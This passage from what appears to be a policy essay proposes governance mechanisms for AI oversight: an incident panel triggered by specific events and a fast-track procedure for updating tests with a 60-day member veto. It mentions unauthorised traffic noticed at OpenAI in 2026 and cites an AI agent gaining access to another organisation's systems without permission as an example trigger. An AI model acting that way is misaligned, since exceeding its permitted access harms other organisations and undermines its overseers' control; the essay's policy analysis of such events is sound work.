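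The panel also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on someone recognising a disaster. Three of the four kinds of critical incident in California's law involve harm that has already happened. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A better trigger would be a specific event, such as an AI agent gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission, although the panel would sometimes meet over a false alarm.

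Routine technical updates need speed too, but that doesn't justify excluding anyone. Thomas describes how minor changes to financial rules take effect at once, though the supervising agency can reverse them within 60 days. An AI forum's staff could update a test in the same way, with any nine members able to suspend the change within 60 days and send it to a full vote. Nine members could also block the change under the ordinary procedure, so no group would lose a power it already had. But a group would have to notice the change in time, which is hardest for those with few staff.
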